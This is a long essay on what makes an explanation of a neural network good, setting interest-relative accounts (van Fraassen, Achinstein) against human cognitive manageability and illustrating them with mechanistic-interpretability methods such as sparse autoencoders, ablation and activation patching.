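# What makes an explanation of a neural network good: the asker's interests or a human's capacity to follow it

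## Explaining a neural network and judging the explanation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers set during training rather than on rules written by a programmer. Its developers design the training, but not the methods the trained network uses to translate a sentence or predict the shape of a protein, and they almost never know what those methods are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to discover these methods by looking inside the trained network. The explanations it produces describe which internal parts produce a behaviour, and how.

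Researchers have no agreed way to judge these explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that published explanations, in 2023 and 2024, of how the same model solved the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they contradicted each other. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative, relying more on human judgement of experiments than on compact mathematical laws. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), identifies six research orientations, each with a different trade-off between completeness, required resources and applicability.

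There are two rival standards for judging an explanation of a neural network. On an interest-relative account, an explanation's quality depends on what the asker wants to know or do. The other standard is cognitive manageability, the degree to which a person with ordinary limits of memory, time and attention can follow the explanation. These labels are for convenience and don't name two schools of thought, and an author can hold some of each view.

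### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A network's weights, or parameters, are numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from a particular input. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a score for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention heads move information between positions and add their results to the stream. Other components transform each position separately and also add their results to the stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls the stream a shared communication channel.

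Suppose a model reads "Ada Quill opened the shop. At noon Ada" and predicts "Quill" as the next token. The name was not in its training data, so the model must have taken the surname from earlier in the text. Zhao describes a two-part mechanism for this pattern. One part finds the earlier occurrence of the repeated token, and the other copies the token that followed it into the current position.

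A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations, often as a direction in activation space. "This token has appeared before" could be one. To read off a feature encoded as a direction, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. Features seldom correspond to single neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and reports that attention heads have the same problem. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. In the example, it would consist of the matching part, the copying part and the path between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites a larger circuit, in which a model picks the right one of two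 names by detecting the duplicated name, suppressing it and moving the other to the output.

Since neurons make poor units, researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector *a* into a long list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero. Its decoder uses *z* to build a reconstruction *â*. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise the average of

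‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises large or numerous coefficients, and λ sets the rate of exchange between them. The dictionary that comes out is a proposal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, so a different dictionary might have served as well.

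Finding a candidate part is not the same as showing that the network uses it, and for that researchers intervene. In ablation they set a component or feature to zero, or to some neutral baseline, and watch the output. If "Quill" loses its lead, the model needed that component for that input. Activation patching takes two runs. The clean run uses the original sentence. The corrupted run uses "Tom Quill opened the shop. At noon Ada", where the second "Ada" has nothing to match. The researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns:

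ρ = (*m*_patched − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_clean − *m*_corrupted)

Here *m* is the score of "Quill" minus the score of some rival name. If the lead is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 after the patch, then ρ is 0.75, meaning that the copied activation restores three quarters of the lead lost to the corruption. Zhao warns that an activation with a high ρ may not be the only cause, and that one with a low ρ may still matter, because a redundant circuit may be doing the same work.

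### Two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation of a neural network has behavioural faithfulness when the outputs it predicts match the network's outputs. It has explanatory faithfulness when its steps match the network's intermediate steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the distinction precise. At each layer *i*, the explanation implies activations *s*ᵢ, and the network has activations *x*ᵢ. The explanation is explanatorily faithful on a given set of inputs to the extent that *s*ᵢ closely matches *x*ᵢ at every layer.

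On a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2, and a person gets there by adding and then subtracting twelve. Sharkey and colleagues recount a 2023 study of a small transformer that had learned sums of this kind. It used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which turn numbers into waves, and the researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. The explanation "it adds, then subtracts the modulus (twelve, on a clock) if necessary" would predict the network's correct answers but be wrong about how it computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the Fourier account as their example of explanatory faithfulness. They note that some other published explanations match a network's layers less well, and that the network's performance changes noticeably when researchers substitute the explanation for the part it describes.

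Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation good, because perfect faithfulness is easy to achieve.

### A complete and true explanation that explains badly

A computational trace lists, in order, every operation that a network performs on one input, with all the numbers filled in. Every network has a trace for every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation". It is accurate and complete, and if the network *f* turns the input *x* into the output *y*, the trace is a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*.

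GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have long studied, has about 124 million parameters. Each takes part in roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of about 250 million. A person who checked one operation per second without stopping would need nearly eight years to check a single token, and about eighty years to check the ten or so tokens about Ada Quill. For the much larger GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the same calculation gives about eleven thousand years per token.

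Ayonrinde and Jaburi score the trace against a list of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science. It does very well on accuracy, precision, consistency and openness to refutation, and it gives a causal chain without gaps. It fails on simplicity because it does not compress the weights at all, on unification because it treats every input as a separate case, and on fruitfulness because it yields no new predictions. It is also not "hard to vary", their term (after the physicist David Deutsch) for an explanation that nobody can alter slightly without spoiling it. A small change to one weight will typically leave the network's performance as it was. They conclude that the trace is a valid explanation but not a good one.

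This verdict depends on how much weight each virtue gets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary highest, and they support the verdict by appealing to the reader's agreement. Most readers will surely agree, but their agreement still needs a reason, and faithfulness cannot supply it. The trace is behaviourally faithful because it ends in the network's own output. Read literally, the layer-by-layer definition also gives it a perfect score for explanatory faithfulness, because its intermediate steps are the same as the network's. One could exclude the trace by arguing that explanatory faithfulness concerns the algorithm a network runs and not the arithmetic that implements it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do place faithfulness at that level. That may be right, but it excludes the trace for being at the wrong level of description, so it requires an account of what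 makes a level wrong.

One diagnosis is that the trace doesn't answer anyone's specific question. A person who asks why the model wrote "Quill" may want to know why it wrote "Quill" rather than "Tom", or why it wrote a surname rather than a verb. She gets the same enormous record either way, with no sign of which lines bear on her question. An engineer who wants to stop the model from repeating names from private documents gets that same record too. This interest-relative diagnosis has a long history in the philosophy of explanation, notably in the work of Bas van Fraassen.

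The other diagnosis is that nobody can follow the trace. A reader who has reached the second million lines has forgotten the first million, and an explanation too large to hold in mind cannot give a person any understanding, even if it is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fault such explanations as "not very concise or illuminating". The two adjectives could correspond to the two diagnoses, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not choose between them.

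The full trace of GPT-2 small is a poor explanation whether we judge it by the asker's interests or by a human's capacity to follow it. Other cases help separate the two standards. Suppose a network with a dozen weights approves or refuses loans. Its trace fits on an index card and anybody can follow it, but it may still be a poor answer for an applicant who wants to know what she would have to change to get the loan. If so, length is not the only thing that can make a trace a poor explanation. Now suppose somebody with unlimited memory and patience receives the full trace of GPT-2 small, along with the weights. If she could work out the answer to any question she had, then the trace fails the rest of us at least partly because our capacity is limited.

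### A third position, and a way of testing all three

A defender of the ontic account would reject both diagnoses. On this account, an explanation is good because it describes what really produces the behaviour, regardless of who reads it. The trace is then an excellent explanation that is hard to read, just as a thousand-page proof can still be correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Wesley Salmon, distinguish ontic explanations, which refer to real entities, from epistemic ones, which aim to make a thing understandable or predictable and may use idealisations that correspond to nothing in the system. They say an explanation must be ontic to qualify as one in mechanistic interpretability, but they do not measure its quality that way, so they do not hold the ontic account in the strict sense used here.

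A subtler and more attractive version of the account still depends on somebody choosing what to explain. In this version, an explanation should report only the operations that affect whether "Quill" wins, which most of the 250 million do not. Ablation can help to find them, and its results don't depend on anyone's wishes. This would rule out the trace without mentioning readers. But the operations that don't affect "Quill" may well affect something else, and Zhao stresses that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, which somebody has to pick. Zhao requires an explanation to be faithful, and also asks that people can inspect it and that it holds beyond the examples that led to it.

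Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because three things may vary with the audience: which question people ask, what counts as a good answer to a given question, and how the answer must be presented.

The dispute is over what makes an answer good once the question is fixed. Everyone accepts that questions and presentation vary. An auditor and an engineer can ask about different behaviours of the same network, which is consistent with the ontic account because there are different facts to report to each. A newcomer needs the terms defined, and some people want a diagram. On the interest-relative account, even when two people ask the same question about the same behaviour, which of two answers is better can depend on what each person means to do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a claim of this kind when they write that crude interventions, guarantees about performance and scientific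 curiosity may each call for a different level of detail.

Cognitive manageability also has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is advice about presentation, such as breaking the explanation into chapters, drawing the circuit, and naming the features. The strong form is the claim that if no person could follow an explanation, however it was arranged, it is worse as an explanation for that reason.

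These claims make predictions about whether the ranking of explanations changes with the task or the reader. Suppose there are two explanations of the surname copying, a short one that names the matching part and the copying part, and a long one that lists forty components with the size of each contribution. In the first comparison, the reader stays the same, say an engineer with an afternoon to spare, and the task varies. She might have to predict the model's next word on fresh sentences, and then switch the copying off without damaging anything else. If the short explanation helps her more with predicting and the long one helps her more with switching off, the ranking depends on the task, as the interest-relative account predicts. In the second comparison, the task is always to switch the copying off, and the reader is the engineer, a colleague with a month to spend, or a program that can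 hold all forty components at once. If the long explanation is better for the program but the short one is better for the engineer, the ranking depends on capacity, as the strong form of manageability predicts. If the ranking never changes, that supports the ontic account. The ranking could also change in both comparisons, since quality could depend on both task and capacity.

The comparison depends only on whether the ranking of the two explanations changes. A harder task will lower both scores and a quicker reader will raise them, but these shifts alone don't show which explanation is better. The behaviour being explained also has to stay the same when the task changes, or the question changes too. Readers are harder to control, because they differ in what they know as well as in how much they can hold in mind. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the best explanation depends on the interpreter's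 existing concepts, goals and ease of understanding. A fair comparison therefore needs readers with the same training but different amounts of time or memory, which is difficult to arrange with people.

The test also needs a measure of success, and Sharkey and colleagues provide one. They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it or improving its design. A strict ontic theorist can object, with some force, that this begs the question, because it judges explanations by what readers do with them. If the order changes, such a theorist can always reply that the explanations' usefulness has changed but their quality has not. But then the better explanation may be one that serves no task and no reader, such as the trace of GPT-2 small.

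## The argument that explanations depend on the asker's interests

Carl Hempel, the most influential philosopher of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, wanted a standard for explanations that did not depend on who was asking. On his model, an explanation derives the fact to be explained from general laws and particular conditions. Whether the derivation works does not depend on who reads it, just as a mathematical proof is a proof for everybody. The computational trace of GPT-2 small is itself a proof and is largely independent of its reader in the same way. In the 1970s and 1980s, several philosophers argued that a flawless derivation could still fail to explain what somebody wanted explained.

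Hilary Putnam, in *Meaning and the Moral Sciences* (1978), and Alan Garfinkel, in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), both use a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. His answer is true and is a good explanation of why he robs banks rather than, say, grocers, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than earning an honest living. The two questions have the same wording and concern the same robberies, and differ only in the alternatives each man has in mind. Putnam concluded that explanation is interest-relative.

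### A theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image*, turned this observation into a general theory. He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He identifies each question with three things:

*Q* = ⟨*P*ₖ, *X*, *R*⟩

The topic *P*ₖ is the fact the question is about. The contrast class *X* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation *R* determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

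Van Fraassen illustrates the contrast class with Adam. Adam ate the apple rather than the pear because Eve offered him an apple, but he ate it rather than refusing it because of some motive of his own. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls the alternatives that didn't come true "foils" and describes explaining, very roughly, as showing what picked out the actual fact from among them. The relevance relation can vary even when the topic and the foils stay the same. When asked why blood circulates through the body, one person may correctly give a cause (the heart pumps it) and another may correctly give a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues).

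According to van Fraassen, an answer to a why-question has the form "*P*ₖ, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Anyone who gives this answer claims that the topic *P*ₖ is true, that the other members of the contrast class *X* are false, that *A* is true, and that *A* bears the relevance relation *R* to the topic and its contrast class. The word "because" expresses only this last claim. A why-question arises only if the accepted body of theory and information, *K*, implies that the topic is true and the other members of the contrast class are false, and does not rule out every relevant reason. If a model wrote "John", the question "why did it write 'Mary'?" does not arise, and the right response is to correct it.

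Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, identifies two traditional problems that this theory addresses. One is the rejection of requests for explanation, as in the case just given. The other is asymmetry. The length of a tower's shadow can be calculated from the tower's height and the angle of the sun, and the height can be calculated from the shadow's length and the same angle, but normally only the height explains the shadow. Hempel's model does not easily distinguish the two derivations.

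Van Fraassen presents his solution through a story. An aristocrat tells a guest that he built a tower in memory of Marie Antoinette, one foot high for each year since her birth, and that its height explains the long shadow on his terrace. A housemaid tells the guest instead that her master had killed a maid he loved, and that he made the tower that high so its shadow would reach, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. If she is right, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower, because the question in her version is about the aristocrat's purpose.

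Van Fraassen's theory also ranks answers, judging each by how probable *A* is, by how far *A* favours the topic over its foils, and by how it compares with other answers to the same question. One answer "screens off" another if, once we know the first, the second makes no further difference to the probability of the topic. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. A university admits a smaller share of women than of men, so "Janet is a woman" seems to help explain why it turned Janet down. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to the departments that turn most people away. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, her sex makes no further difference to the probability that she was turned down, so the department is the better answer.

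Van Fraassen says he has "rather less confidence" in this ranking than in the rest of the theory. He gives no formula for weighing an answer's probability against how strongly it favours the topic, and he doubts that a single score would be worth having.

### One completion and three questions

Suppose a language model is given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and ranks "Mary" as the most likely next token. Researchers attribute this behaviour to the circuit that suppresses a repeated name. In an example with invented numbers, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 65 per cent, "John" 5 per cent, "the" 10 per cent and everything else 20 per cent. A researcher then ablates the parts that suppress the repeated name. "Mary" and "John" now get 35 per cent each, and the other probabilities stay the same.

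Someone might ask why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John". The odds of "Mary" against "John" are 13 to 1 with the suppressing parts in place and 1 to 1 without them. These parts strongly favour the topic, "Mary", so "because the model suppresses the name that occurs twice" is a good answer. Other parts of the network may greatly raise the score of every name in the sentence, but they raise "Mary" and "John" equally, so citing them does not answer this question. An answer could even lower the probability of "Mary" and still be good, provided that it lowered the probability of "John" much more. Van Fraassen gives a schematic case in which one of ten equally likely candidates becomes slightly less probable but ends up far ahead of the other nine.

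Someone could also ask why the model predicts a name rather than "the", since the sentence could have continued "to the dog". The two names together have a probability of 70 per cent, against 10 per cent for "the", and the ablation leaves these odds of 7 to 1 unchanged. The suppressing parts, which fully answered the previous question, are therefore irrelevant to this one. The relevant parts are those that raise the probability of names already in the text. To find them, a researcher might compare the original with a sentence that has no obvious recipient, such as "When the rain stopped, John gave a drink to".

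Someone might also ask why the model succeeds on the original sentence but not on a paraphrase. Suppose the model reads "John went to the store with Mary and bought a drink, which he gave to" and wrongly continues with "John". This question compares two inputs rather than two outputs. A list of the parts that produced "Mary" in the original sentence would not answer it, because the list doesn't show what happens to those parts in the paraphrase. The asker needs to know that the mechanism responds to a repeated token. The paraphrase refers to John the second time as "he", so neither name is repeated and the mechanism has nothing to suppress. Someone who only asked why the model chose "Mary" over "John" in the original did not need to know whether the mechanism tracks repeated words or tracks who is giving the drink.

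The relevance relation can change as well. Someone who asks why the model writes "Mary" rather than "John" may want to know about its training. The answer is then perhaps that people in ordinary text seldom give drinks to themselves, which is compatible with the answer about suppression.

The experiments also involve contrast classes. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* and the chapter that follows it in the same book, van Fraassen discusses statements about what would have happened if something had been different. One speaker knows that a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder and says if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another knows that Tom is careful and would disconnect the fuse before lighting it, and says there would be no explosion. They don't contradict each other, because each holds something different fixed.

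A researcher using activation patching makes the same choice when picking the corrupted sentence. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the right answer, so the experiment tests what distinguishes the two names. Removing the recipient tests what distinguishes names from "the". A component can restore most of the behaviour in one experiment (a patching score ρ near 1) and almost none in the other, and both measurements are correct. Readers therefore need to know the corrupted sentence to interpret a patching score, just as they need the priest's question to interpret Sutton's answer.

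### From the question to the purpose

All of this makes the question depend on the asker, which a defender of the ontic account can accept. Once the question is why "Mary" rather than "John", and is about the network's internal causes, the suppressing parts favour "Mary" by 13 to 1 whoever asks, because van Fraassen's ranking uses probabilities rather than the asker's wishes. Supporting the interest-relative account still requires a case in which the question stays the same but the ranking changes with the asker's purpose.

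Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) comes closer to this. Achinstein starts with the act of explaining, in which a speaker utters words intending to make something understandable to an audience. One can then judge the explanation partly by whether it suits its audience. An engineer examining the model may want the layer and number of each suppressing head, while a schoolteacher wants to hear that the model avoids the repeated name. This could still be a difference in presentation, though, since both receive parts of the same account.

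Philosophers of AI have taken up both ideas. In a 2019 paper on what he called the pragmatic turn in explainable AI, Andrés Páez argued that the field should aim to help the people who deal with a system understand it. His *Axe the X in XAI* goes further and proposes dropping the word "explanation". It disputes a claim by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) that no phenomenon is too complex to explain. They reason that a derivation with more premises is harder to follow but is still a derivation. Their explanation of an image classifier lists every weight, the input values and the resulting output, which amounts to a computational trace.

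Páez objects that nobody can check such a list, since there is no direct access to a network's hidden layers. That is wrong for any network whose weights a researcher has, because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, interpretability researchers can observe such a network exactly and intervene anywhere in it. Páez's better objection is that even when all the parameters are visible, it is unclear how they relate to the features of the input, because in a nonlinear system the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. He proposes asking instead whether an agent can use the system successfully. This largely preserves the traditional concept of explanation, including the requirement that explanations be true, and makes understanding, rather than explanation, depend on purposes.

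In *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson keep the term "explainability" but treat it as relative to a context, an audience and a purpose. They apply the idea to a medical model that predicts which patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports Carlos Zednik's view that interpretability is plural and serves the needs of different stakeholders. Oh distinguishes computer scientists, who typically ask how a model turns inputs into outputs, from scientists in other fields, who ask how the outputs bear on the phenomenon they study. Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021) similarly treats "black box" as a relative term. A neural network is entirely open in one sense, because anyone who has it can read off all its parameters and activities, so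 it can be a black box only relative to some further goal or query.

Most of these arguments show only that people ask different questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the stronger claim that explanations are "value-laden", because different uses call for different levels of detail. For interpretability, they reject the sociologist Max Weber's view that scientists should keep their values out of their scientific reasoning. They think interpretability is more like climate science or public health than theoretical physics, because researchers' intended applications influence how much evidence they require before accepting a result.

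They connect value-ladenness with a remark by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision" (*Dmitry's Koan*, 2025). He considers this true but a bit banal until one looks at the extremes. At the most precise, an interpretation would have to account for every bit of accumulated noise. At the coarsest, a table of which words tend to follow which would count as an interpretation of a large language model, because it accounts for most of the model's cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how well it predicts the next token. Nobody would accept either, and Vaintrob complains that papers often don't say what level of precision between the two they are aiming for.

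Two people can agree on van Fraassen's three ingredients (the topic, the contrast class and the relevance relation) and still want different levels of precision. Precision is therefore where the asker's purposes are most likely to affect the quality of an answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat Vaintrob's remark as a direct consequence of value-ladenness, but the remark doesn't by itself establish who or what determines the scale. Under a proposal of Vaintrob's, the scale would depend largely on the network. A researcher would add a controlled kind of noise to the network's weights and look for the most degraded version that still shows the effect she is studying. That version should have lost many small, irrelevant behaviours. He compares this to heating hydrogen gas until the molecules break up and only the atoms remain. If mechanisms dropped out one at a time, at well-separated levels of noise,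 a network would have natural scales of description that didn't depend on anyone's purposes. Vaintrob himself doubts that the levels will usually be so cleanly separated, and where they overlap, someone has to choose the scale. In physics the temperatures at which different forces matter lie many orders of magnitude apart, but he thinks this probably doesn't happen in AI.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, extend the argument to how researchers divide a network into parts. They reject the assumption of the "One True Decomposition" and say that the level of mechanism that matters most depends largely on researchers' practical goals, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their comparison with biology gives this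 view limited support. A neuron fires because ion channels open and close, so an account of the channels fits inside an account of the neuron, and a biologist who chooses between them is choosing which question to ask. Researchers' purposes would affect how decompositions rank only if two of them divided the network along different lines, with neither fitting inside the other, and both were offered as answers to the same question. Williams and colleagues do allow for such cross-cutting models, but whether networks really contain rival decompositions is an empirical question.

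### The objection that anything could explain anything

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that if askers may choose the relevance relation, nothing stops them from choosing a silly one. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, set out Kitcher and Salmon's main example. The topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class contains the other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets on that day then seems to count as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon argue more generally that for any two true propositions, there will be some context in which one is the only explanation of the other.

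The same trick works on a language model. Suppose someone asks why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John" and stipulates that only alphabetical reasons are relevant. "Because M comes after J" is true and is the required kind of reason.

Van Fraassen did limit which factors can be relevant to an explanation. Lloyd and Anderson, following the philosopher Alan Richardson, quote van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines the possible factors, and the context selects among them. On this account, the right response to the astrological question is to reject it. Lloyd and Anderson therefore accuse Kitcher and Salmon of a logical error for examining how van Fraassen would grade the answers to a question he would never have accepted.

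Kitcher and Salmon have a further argument that this reply doesn't obviously answer. They say that if van Fraassen adds constraints to exclude the astrologer, he has to admit that theories have an objective virtue beyond agreeing with what we observe. He denies that they do. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* he calls explanatory power a pragmatic virtue, which may give us reasons to use a theory but no extra reason to believe it.

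Lloyd and Anderson answer that the pragmatist needs only what is relevant according to the accepted theories of the time. In their example, Bill asks why one person in a group of research subjects developed lung cancer, and he wants an answer in terms of smoking history. Jane replies that this subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick objects that smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer. If Dick got this from a tarot reader, he has no right to reject the question and can at most admit that he doesn't know the answer. If he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, he may reject the question. What is relevant would change if the science changed, but it doesn't depend on what Bill, Jane or Dick wants.

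This defence works well for lung cancer but is weaker for neural networks, where there is much less accepted theory to supply the list. Williams and colleagues note that people often describe mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", with several foundational problems still open. Researchers therefore have to rely on experiments for some of what theory provides in medicine, but these experiments are easy to run. For instance, if they change "Mary" to "Anna" in the example sentence and the model then writes "Anna", the alphabetical explanation is wrong.

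But experiments of this kind exclude too little, because they show only that a factor makes a difference, and in a large network very many factors make some difference. Van Fraassen's example is the extinct Irish elk. The elk's speed, the shape of its hooves and the distribution of its food were all real causal factors, since a difference in any of them might have saved the species. Biologists nevertheless explain the extinction by the enormous antlers, which sexual selection had favoured and which encumbered the animals. Van Fraassen says that the context makes the antlers salient. The ontic theorist needs some other reason for mentioning the antlers and leaving out the hooves, or for mentioning the suppressing heads and leaving out ten thousand small contributions from elsewhere in the network.

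### Fixed facts and chosen questions

Several philosophers have tried to give the asker's interests a role in explanation without letting them determine the explanatory facts. Peter Railton, whose 1981 account Lloyd and Anderson discuss, imagines an "ideal explanatory text" for each fact, including laws and derivations. A remark explains the fact to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about what the text contains. Salmon adopted the idea, holding that the ideal text contains everything objectively relevant and that interests determine only which parts are salient. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Someone who asks "why this rather than that?" wants to know how the actual history differs from the history the alternative would have had.

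Ayonrinde and Jaburi are close to this camp, despite what they say about values. They hold that a trained network has a unique "ur-explanation", the idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this account. The ur-explanation has the same role as Railton's ideal text, and how much of it a reader needs depends on the reader's interests.

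Lloyd and Anderson reply to Railton and Salmon that nobody can consult the ideal text. Scientists have only their current theories to go by, so those who believe in the text and those who don't will accept the same questions, give the same answers and rank those answers the same way. Believing in the text therefore adds only a metaphysical commitment. They think the remaining disagreement is about realism, that is, whether science aims at truths beyond what can be observed, and that the study of explanation won't settle it.

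This reply loses some of its force for neural networks. Van Fraassen concentrates on salient factors partly because describing the whole net of causes, even in a small region, is almost always impossible. It is impossible for an elk, but a researcher can print out the whole net for GPT-2 small. The ontic theorist can therefore point to this trace and check a short explanation against it line by line. But the trace is only the lowest layer of an ideal text. It contains no general principles, nothing about other inputs, and no account of why training produced these weights. On those matters, interpretability researchers are in the position Lloyd and Anderson describe and can consult only their best current theory.

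Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), offers a way to decide which details belong in an explanation without appealing to salience. His method starts with a set of causal facts that entails the thing to be explained, then removes or blurs details for as long as what remains still entails it. The remaining facts are the ones that made a difference. In the example, this would also settle how precise the explanation should be. Explaining why "Mary" beat "John" at all requires very few decimal places and only some of the small contributions, while explaining why the odds were 13 to 1 and not 12 to 1 requires many more of both. On this view, the topic determines the right amount of detail. Vaintrob's scale of precision is part of the question, and a person who wants to guarantee a model's behaviour and a person who only wants to steer it are asking about different facts.

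This is probably the best answer to the claim that explanations are value-laden, and it covers a large share of cases. It works less well for explanations that are only approximately right, as nearly all explanations of networks are. At the suggestion of the researcher Nora Belrose, Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend Vaintrob's remark to say that one interprets a network at a given precision and also by a given metric of precision. Which of two approximate explanations ranks higher can depend on the metric.

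Suppose that two explanations of the Mary-and-John behaviour each predict how far the correct name's score leads the other name's on a hundred sentences. One explanation, the steady one, is off by 0.1 every time. The other, the patchy one, is exact on ninety-nine sentences and off by 5 on the remaining one. The patchy explanation has a lower average error (0.05 against 0.1) but a higher worst error (5 against 0.1). A researcher who wants to describe what the model typically does has reason to choose the patchy explanation, while an engineer who has to promise that nothing will go badly wrong has reason to choose the steady one. Both ask why the correct name beats the other name on these sentences, and both want the internal causes.

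A follower of Strevens can say that the two are asking different questions, one about what usually happens and the other about what always happens. That may be right in this case. But if every difference in purpose counts as a difference in the question, then it is true by definition that purposes don't affect the quality of an answer to a fixed question, and we learn nothing about explanations from it. The pragmatist can make the opposite claim trivial in the same way, by counting every difference in usefulness as a difference in quality.

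Neither side has to judge an explanation by how satisfied the asker feels. Salmon warns, in a passage that Thompson quotes, that people may be content with a defective explanation and discontented with a legitimate one. Van Fraassen's theory avoids this problem because the asker's contentment plays no part in his ranking of explanations. But the ranking has no rule for weighing its criteria against each other. For example, one explanation of the suppressing heads may be nearly certain but favour "Mary" only modestly, while a bolder one favours "Mary" strongly but has an even chance of being false. A theorist who denies that purposes matter to this choice needs to derive such a rule from the network or from the logic of explanation. Van Fraassen knew of none, and neither Railton's text nor Lewis's causal histories provide one.

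## The argument that an explanation must be one a limited human can follow

Limits on human memory and attention might provide such a rule. Whatever two people want from an explanation of a network, neither can keep forty interacting components in mind at once, so both have a reason to prefer an explanation with fewer parts. No book has developed this idea as fully as *The Scientific Image* developed the interest-relative account. Philosophers worked out most of the argument's parts in separate work on computer simulations and physical theories.

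The nearest thing to a complete statement of this argument for neural networks comes from neuroscience, where researchers sometimes train a network to imitate part of the brain and then use it as a model of that part. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, set out and criticise an argument that the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta made about these models in 2021. She compares two ways of estimating arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. An algorithm from 1986 relies on assumptions that scientists know to be false, but it is simple and surprisingly useful. A neural network from 2012 is accurate but opaque. Chirimuuta argues that even if someone wrote out the trained network's equations, they would be far less intelligible than the old algorithm, because they would be nonlinear and have many more terms.

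Crook and Kästner distinguish two problems. The first is that training produced the network's method, so nobody has an explanation of it to begin with. Reverse engineering may solve that problem. The second is that the explanation researchers uncover may be too complicated to follow, and more reverse engineering will not make it simpler. This does not worry Crook and Kästner, because a complicated model can still teach neuroscientists a lot about the brain if somebody interprets it. That is less reassuring in interpretability research, where people want to understand the network itself.

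### Opacity, intelligibility and compression

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the problem its usual name, epistemic opacity. On his 2009 definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that matter to knowing what the process does and whether to trust it. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anybody could check. His definition of essential opacity refers to the knower's nature and does not mention what she wants, but applying it requires someone to decide which elements are relevant. If every operation GPT-2 small performs to produce one token is relevant, the process is opaque to every human being, but it may not be if only a few hundred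 are.

For Henk de Regt, a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), the paper that Páez disputes, quotes de Regt's view that scientific understanding requires an explanation based on an intelligible theory. A physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed vessel will raise the pressure. Similarly, somebody who knows that certain heads suppress a repeated name can see that swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout the sentence should swap the model's answer. Somebody who has only the computational trace would need to work through a new one to find that out.

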